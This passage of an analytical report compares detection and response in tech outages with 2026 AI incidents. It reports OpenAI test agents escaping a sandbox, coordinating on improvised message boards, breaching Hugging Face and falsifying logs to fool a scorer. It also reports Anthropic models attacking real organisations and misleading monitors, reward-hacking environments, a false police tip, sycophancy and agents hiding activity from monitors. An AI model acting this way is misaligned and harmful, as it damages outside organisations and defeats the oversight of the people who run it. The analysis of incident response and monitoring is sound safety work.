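Other outages had different causes. Officials told ABC News that the aviation failure began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The new line flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, and flights across the country stopped for more than four hours. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. It has not disclosed what the fix was for.

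Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that detection had become dramatically better without "a correction system that's equally sped up". His colleague Vasant Dhar objected that nobody had fully explained the outages. Dhar's caution seems right for the outages as a group, since the NSA case is the only one that an official has linked on the record to newly found flaws. Still, *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports other evidence of strain: firms that respond to security incidents have so much work that they are turning customers away.

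### Recovering quickly instead of failing rarely

Many software companies accept that their services will fail and concentrate on recovering fast. Yearly downtime is the number of failures multiplied by how long each lasts, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer faster recovery to fewer failures. A service that fails 12 times a year for an hour each time is down for 12 hours, and halving either the number of failures or their length saves six hours.

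The practical argument for working on T is that engineers can prevent only the failures they foresee, while a good way to restore the previous version works against most faults in new code, including unforeseen ones. Trying to lower n by releasing less often can also backfire, because each release then contains more changes and it is harder to tell which one caused a problem. A typical team instead releases a small change to perhaps 1% of users, watches for errors, and automatically restores the old version if errors increase.

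The best-known evidence comes from *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which draws on several years of surveys of software teams. Teams that released changes more often also restored service faster, and faster recovery did not come with more failures. But the teams reported their own performance, and well-run companies may be better at all of these things. Outages also vary so much in length that a company often can't tell from its average recovery time whether it has improved, as Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, showed by simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021).

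Time to restore service includes the time it takes to notice the failure. The practice therefore supports detection and response together over prevention, as the hospital comparisons did, but not response over detection.

Rollback also depends on conditions that several of the cases above did not meet. The change has to be small and recent, so that engineers know what to reverse. Microsoft's defect had been spreading since the summer, so undoing the latest upgrade might not have removed it. The old version also has to be available, and Kutscher describes ransomware groups deleting backups and attacking the systems that victims would use to rebuild.

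Above all, fast recovery helps much only if the harm builds up over time, as it does when a web page fails to load. It helps little when a failure publishes medical records, because most of that harm is immediate and permanent. In the title of his 2010 essay, John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, recommended fast recovery only "for most types" of failure.

### What carries over to AI incidents

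A misbehaving model usually runs on its developer's own machines, whereas the intruder in most data breaches is an outsider who chose where to hide. The developer can record everything the model does, keep the records indefinitely and, in principle, switch the model off. Spies go undetected for months largely because they occupy devices that nobody monitors, and a developer can avoid leaving such gaps. The 183 days that data breaches go unnoticed is therefore not, by itself, a good estimate for AI incidents.

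A malicious employee may be a closer comparison. Like an AI agent, such a person works inside the organisation with legitimate access, so harmful actions look much like ordinary ones. The employer can dismiss the person at once, but only after finding out who it is. In IBM's 2025 figures, malicious insiders took 194 days to identify, longer than any other cause except attacks through suppliers, and another 66 days to contain.

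The advantage also disappears once a model acts on someone else's systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could not switch them off, just as any other breached company cannot switch off an outside intruder. Ending the agents' runs wouldn't necessarily have repaired the damage, since an agent can leave stolen passwords or altered files behind, much as human intruders leave software that survives a restart.

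AI incidents may resemble either the breach figures or the backlog of software flaws, depending partly on whether the AI system hides its failures. Flaws in code have become easy to detect because they stay in place while a scanner searches for them, but detecting intruders is still slow because they react to the search. If a model makes the same careless mistake whenever it meets a certain kind of task, its developer could find many examples quickly and then, like curl's maintainers, run short of people to judge which ones matter. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test is more like an intruder, so the breach figures are a better guide to the risk.

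The developer controls the model, as Mozilla controls Firefox, and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to accept a patch. But a model's weights come from training, so the developer can't find and rewrite faulty lines of code as Mozilla's engineers can. The developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, though if the behaviour developed gradually over months of training, recent checkpoints will have it too, much as Microsoft's defect had been in place since the summer.

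## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report gives the times of dozens of events, which allows a much more detailed comparison of detection and response than breach statistics do. But nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

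The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with several of its usual safeguards off to measure the most that the models could do. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. But they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

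### The warnings of May and June

The behaviour began during training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain what the team did about it.

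Detection therefore worked fairly well in May, since someone noticed the internet access within days at most. Mowshowitz's *What Happened* reports that on 11 June, about two weeks after the team's sighting, OpenAI began training the research model that later led the attack. The message board was open while the model trained. OpenAI has since found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often over one of the training runs behind this model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

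Closing the board in late May would have given the model less chance to learn these habits, though it might have learned some of them anyway. OpenAI also found rare cases of agents improvising other channels during training, and thinks they were extending what they had learned from legitimate teamwork exercises.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and correctly concluded that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that people expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking, much as the retailer's engineer assumed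 that the clean-up explained her alert.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server, and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and add-ons that let agents run their own commands. They concluded that someone had taken administrator control of the server and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC.

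The technical response was fast. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They also blocked the flaw agents had used and restricted the requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a "side effect", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

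The leaders of this response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They thought they were dealing with a security fault in a server, so they repaired the server. One team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June, but the information had not reached the leaders. In medicine, rescue is divided into recognising, relaying and reacting, and in this case the relaying failed.

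OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

Mowshowitz considers the restart a worse failure than the breach, because OpenAI went on training models that had learned to cheat with the board's help. OpenAI's account supports the claim that training continued, since it records no halt to these models' training before late July. But Mowshowitz wrote before the technical report came out, and he assumed that the people who approved the restart had understood what they saw. In a later post, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains instead that staff saw the board more than once and decided not to halt the work or tell their superiors. That fits what happened in June, but it goes further than the evidence for May. OpenAI has said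 only that a team observed the activity that month, and perhaps nobody made a decision at all.

Even without knowing about the board, the leaders had good reason to wait. Agents in a test had just taken over a server, and staff had patched the flaws they knew of but had not addressed the models' readiness to look for more. The agents then found a flaw that nobody at OpenAI had known about. Lifting containment before removing the threat is the mistake Gruetzemacher warns against.

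### The breach

The fullest account of the agents' side comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

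Within hours of finding the board, the agents could already produce a correct-looking answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

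On 9 July agents ran commands inside an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July and were running their own commands there by 16:07. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords for many of its internal services.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had shrunk by then, because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, had stopped running around the start of 12 July. METR could not find out why. Nothing in either investigation suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped them on purpose.

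Hugging Face contained the intrusion about two days after it began, without knowing who the attacker was. But a safeguard against misuse reduced its capacity to respond. Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. The next day, as a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating the alert, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and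 the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, though state laws on reporting AI incidents set thresholds too high to require it.

### How long each stage took

The exact times in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Delay | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) to a team's sighting (late May) | About 2 weeks | Detection |
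| That sighting to the responders' finding about the board (27 June) | About a month | Recognition |
| That finding to the server's shutdown (5 July) | 8 days | Decision |
| Start of the security incident to the rebuilt server (5–6 July) | 5 hours 26 minutes | Containment (partial) |
| Agents' return to the internet (8 July) to the next alert (19 July) | 11 days 12 hours | Detection |
| That alert to the first stopped runs (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognition and decision |
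| First stopped runs to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint (29 July) | 10 days | Containment |

Detection took about 25 days, recognition and decision about 40, and containment about 10. Recognition, decision and containment together therefore took about twice as long as detection. The division between recognition and decision is less certain. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew what the agents were doing but evidently not how serious it was, so those eight days could also count as recognition.

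Days are a poor measure of harm, though. The serious harm to other companies happened between 9 and 13 July, during the 11 and a half days when OpenAI received no alert. Schwartau's rule is that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. The agents took about 77 hours from their return to the internet to their first theft from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's next alert came 276 hours after their return. Even an instant response to that alert would have come more than eight days after the first theft.

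Some of the harm to OpenAI itself came after the security tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and by 16:00 they had full control of one of the machines beneath the package server. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, and a faster response would have prevented much of this later harm.

### Containing the models

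Once OpenAI understood the incident, it did far more than it had on 5 July. Within hours, responders had disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company, cut off outbound network access for this kind of research, and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

Dealing with the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job using the family of research models involved, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down another, lightly used checkpoint from the same family.

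OpenAI reports that the leftover checkpoint caused no harm, but the checkpoint shows that the company didn't have a complete list of where its models were running. To switch a model off, a developer has to be able to find every copy of it.

Restricting one family of models might not have removed the threat. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, though OpenAI stresses that its later training was different. Mowshowitz regards this as one of the two most important new facts in the technical report. It suggests that the behaviour was not limited to one experimental model, and that any model that reached the server could use what the earlier agents had left there.

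OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Mowshowitz puts the computing cost of the initial investigation at about $7 million and expects larger costs from moving whole teams onto repairs and from permanent new precautions.

How far OpenAI has repaired its models is less clear. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to return every affected model to a checkpoint from before the message board existed, and wrote in August that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had done this for any model except the main one. OpenAI's published plan relies more on new training, such as rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible. OpenAI has not said in its report or the accompanying post that it rolled back the other models.

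According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for the release of details that others in the industry could study.

### What outsiders could check

METR's investigation confirms much of what the agents did but almost nothing about OpenAI's response. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about the agents' behaviour and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR's researchers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and what the leaders knew on 5 July.

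OpenAI is more credible here than usual because these facts embarrass it. But a company can admit a mistake without saying who made it or why, and OpenAI has published no messages or testimony from the staff involved. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's post from the same day says "should have".

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the main model, so they could not test what it would have done under other conditions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR states that the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes in the text.

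The amount of material was also a problem. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that the researchers took some time to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and once failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

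If a company can understand an incident only by having an AI model read the records, it depends on that model being accurate and honest. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. The two claims conflict unless those logs are different from the ones METR received. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a future model could use the same ability against a monitor.

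Jackson and Ford object mainly that OpenAI decided who investigated and what the investigators saw. METR's Ajeya Cotra agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering for such investigations. States may yet force OpenAI to disclose more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### The case for detection and the case for response

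Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats the incident mainly as a failure of detection. OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, and the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. This account is certainly right about July. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting) on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

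Extending the monitors would probably have helped a great deal, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, including their doubts about whether they should be attacking another company.

OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach needs two qualifications. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour, at least in its review of past runs. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one. The warning might also have come too late for the first victim. Agents broke into the Modal customer's application about 44 hours before they stole anything from Hugging Face, so a page 24 hours before the Hugging Face breach would not have prevented that intrusion.

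The case that response limited safety starts with the warnings OpenAI received. People saw forbidden behaviour in late May, on 27 June and again on 5 July, but never stopped the models for more than a couple of days. The restart is the strongest evidence, because by then the warning was unmistakable and had reached the leaders responsible. If they had suspended ExploitGym for two weeks, the July attack would not have happened in the form it did. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early warnings contributed.

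Better monitoring would have been enough to prevent the breach of Hugging Face only if staff had responded to the page that OpenAI describes the way they responded on 19 July. That day, they began stopping the test less than six hours after the alert. At that speed, a warning 24 hours before the breach would have left about 18 hours to spare. On 27 June, however, staff investigated, understood the activity and let it continue for eight days. The same response in July would have let the breach go ahead.

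With better detection, they might have stopped the agents. A chain-of-thought monitor would have shown them agents writing that they were attacking a real company, which is much harder to explain away than a network scan during a hacking test. Better detection could therefore also have helped them recognize what was happening. But the team in May saw agents on the internet without permission, and no one stopped them either.

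Management decisions also affected how much OpenAI could detect. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report, based partly on emails, that two employees had told executives that models were not being properly monitored during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could be released on time, and added no new security measures. If this is accurate, the lack of monitoring in July was partly a failure to act on the employees' warning.

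Prevention may still be the better investment. OpenAI found afterwards that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its public products use. Those instructions already existed, so using them would have taken little work, but they might have made the test less useful for measuring what the models could do without restraint. Removing the impossible tasks would not have had this drawback, although it's sometimes hard to tell which tasks are impossible.

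During the breach itself, detection was the limiting factor, because a better response could not have begun without an alert. Over the whole period from May, the easiest improvement was probably to pass on what staff had already seen and keep the test suspended until someone understood it, which would have taken little new technology. The technical response was comparatively quick both times, at least in stopping the immediate activity, so the incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI mainly lacked the means to stop its agents.

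### The new response rules

OpenAI's changes address both detection and response. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers every other use with tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

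A second time limit starts when responders are paged. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

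The alert of 19 July gives a rough idea of what the rule could achieve. Pausing the agents within an hour of 12:03 would have stopped them about 100 minutes before they read the 956 secrets. But the responders would have had to know which agents to stop, and they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is therefore developing tools to halt every run of a given test, or every agent of a given type, across the company. The checkpoint found on 29 July shows why these tools need an accurate inventory.

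The rule might not have changed what happened in June. OpenAI describes it in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a conventional security tool. More importantly, the responders in June confirmed that the activity was real and judged it acceptable, which a rule about false positives doesn't clearly forbid.

Another part of the plan addresses this more directly. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, whether a monitor or an employee notices them, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a list, the message board would have been escalated to senior staff in May, however harmless it looked to the team that found it.

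The plan also specifies who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The retailer's night engineer lacked the authority to pause or end a run, but at OpenAI the restart was the bigger problem. Naming the person who approves a restart will help only if that person learns what other teams have seen, and the leaders on 5 July did not. OpenAI intends to specify which security, safety and research teams must take part in each response, which should make such gaps in information less likely.

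Every pause will delay a test or a training run, and many alerts will turn out to be harmless. OpenAI accepted long delays after the attack on Hugging Face, when the industry was watching, but the New York Times reported that executives had been unwilling to slow testing a few months earlier. The 30-minute rule will depend on whether staff believe it is acceptable to stop an expensive run for an alert that proves harmless.

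## Other AI incidents compared

OpenAI's staff failed to act on a warning in June 2026 and then received no warning for most of the July attack. One incident can't show which of these failures is more common. Other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI went wrong at different stages.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its test records for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

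Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, although the instructions said it had none.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

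The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so detection took about three months. Neither Anthropic, Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. The response was much faster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when it had found only transcripts in which a model might have been online. It confirmed the incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, though one of the organisations had not replied by the end of the month.

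OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had let their test continue on 27 June after confirming what the agents were doing. Anthropic probably had an easier decision, since OpenAI's disclosure had just shown how badly such a test could go. Stopping Anthropic's tests protected only future victims. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed.

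Monitoring during the runs could have prevented much more. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic gave a timeline of the Mythos 5 run, which had about 1,880 actions. The model reached the internet at action 30 and settled on its plan by action 70, but it didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, because PyPI required an email address and the model struggled to get one. The runs in these incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, staff would have had between 7 and 25 hours to stop the model after it first went online and before it published the package. The retailer in the earlier example took about two hours to respond to its alert, which would have been fast enough.

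Anthropic had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had the same gap. Both companies monitored least closely where they had deliberately turned off other safeguards to measure what a model could do.

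More monitoring wouldn't necessarily have been enough, because the monitor also has to judge correctly. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and these missed the Mythos 5 case. They accepted the model's repeated claim that the internet around it was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

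Anthropic also took time to understand what it had found. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September, 47 days after identifying the incidents, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. The delay matters because closing an internet connection can fix an operational failure but not biased or reckless reasoning. In a recreated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

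The September follow-up added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluators who had also investigated OpenAI. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Giving models a reliable way to quit might have prevented some of the harm without any monitor or human decision.

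Government testers had a similar problem with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This rate isn't comparable with six in 141,006, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, while in many of the 141,006 runs the model probably never got online.

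### The false police tip

Anthropic took almost as long to discover the next incident, which involved a much weaker model. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention forms.

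ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, and detection accounted for almost nine-tenths of it.

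The nine days are harder to excuse, however. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete (on 8 October, by its own account). But the police only needed to know which tip was false to discard it, and didn't need a technical review for that.

The delay did little harm. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An ordinary spam filter had contained the incident before anyone detected it. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days looking for a nonexistent person or suspecting a real one.

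The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked all the reported cases in testing, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools, so the result is only modest evidence that they would block a new one.

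### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Some failures occurred after detection had worked. AI developers train models on many practice tasks, called environments, which automatically reward success. If an environment has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag such environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

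Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed, but it describes the conditions they worked in. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and each flag still needed a human decision. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up, and maintainers of open-source software had asked Anthropic to give them the same.

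Dismissing a flagged problem can have serious consequences later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its monitors or reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated companies' systems. Normal training contains a far smaller share of such environments, so the experiment exaggerates their effect. Still, Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the break-ins of 2026. If it is right, some causes of those incidents had been detected months earlier, and the incidents count partly as failures of recognition.

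The company now plans to make it harder to dismiss a flag and to make its monitors more accurate. The first change alone could backfire, since reviewers who have to justify every dismissal will get through fewer flags.

### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the most serious case of detection without an adequate response, OpenAI in June 2025 flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

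OpenAI accepts those facts. It said after the shooting that the conversations had not met its standard for contacting the police, which at the time required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that several employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account, so the ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT.

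Lawsuits allege that staff recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. The government of British Columbia has also sued, and asserts that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

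If the lawsuits are right about the recommendations, employees recognised the danger and the failure was the decision not to report it. If OpenAI is right, its staff read the messages and did not see an imminent threat, which would be a failure to recognise the danger, or perhaps a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Employees whom executives overrule need the authority to report threats themselves, while those who misjudge threats need training or help from professionals who assess violence.

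Even if OpenAI should have called the police, it is uncertain whether a single call would have made a difference. A call in June would have given the police eight months to act. But they already knew of the household. Officers had visited several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report of violent conversations might have changed how the police saw these visits, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

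Privacy is also a serious argument against reporting more accounts. Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot and that 100 of them are planning an attack. If a monitor flags 90 of the 100 and only one in 100,000 of the other users, it will flag about 8,000 harmless people, and only about 1% of its flags will be correct. Many of the harmless people will be writing fiction, expressing anger or asking for help with thoughts that frighten them. OpenAI argued after the shooting that police who arrive without warning can distress young people and their families. Such a visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, those who most need to talk to someone may stop talking to it, and those who intend violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

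This argument is strongest against sending every flag to the police, and weaker against reporting the few accounts that human reviewers consider dangerous enough to ban for violence. For these, a company could consult threat assessment specialists, who would decide whether the police need to know.

The shooting also cannot show how often it is wrong to stay silent about a banned user. The public knows about this account only because its owner later killed people. OpenAI has presumably banned many other users for violent content who never hurt anyone, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how likely a banned user was to attack.

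### Late disclosure of the German wiki case

OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit but few people still used, as a message board, apparently before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the findings of the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Over about two months, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat in tests, hack and hide their activity from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

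The wiki's moderators noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. One agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The moderators had detected the problem but could not stop it, because the agents were running on someone else's computers. According to the researchers, the activity ended abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. They infer that OpenAI's employees discovered the agents there and shut them down. If so, the agents were stopped quickly once people with the ability to shut them down found out.

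OpenAI confirmed the case in September, only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, which doesn't address the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but did not say when. Later that month, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

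Slow disclosure by one company can also delay detection at others. Anthropic started its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and within a day it found break-ins dating back to April. If OpenAI had published the wiki case promptly, Anthropic might have started looking weeks earlier, though agents posting on a wiki would have been less alarming than an attack on another company.

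Google was slow to disclose an incident too. In May its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. Google says the model stopped each time.

### Rolling back a public product

Developers have responded fastest to faults that millions of users could see. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some of their bad ideas. Complaints spread over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

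It took about three days to detect and recognise the fault. A partial fix followed within hours, and removing the fault completely took another two days. OpenAI could do this because it still had the earlier version, ran the model on its own machines and knew exactly which change to reverse. It could also restore the old version before it understood the cause. It later traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollback couldn't undo the advice people had already received.

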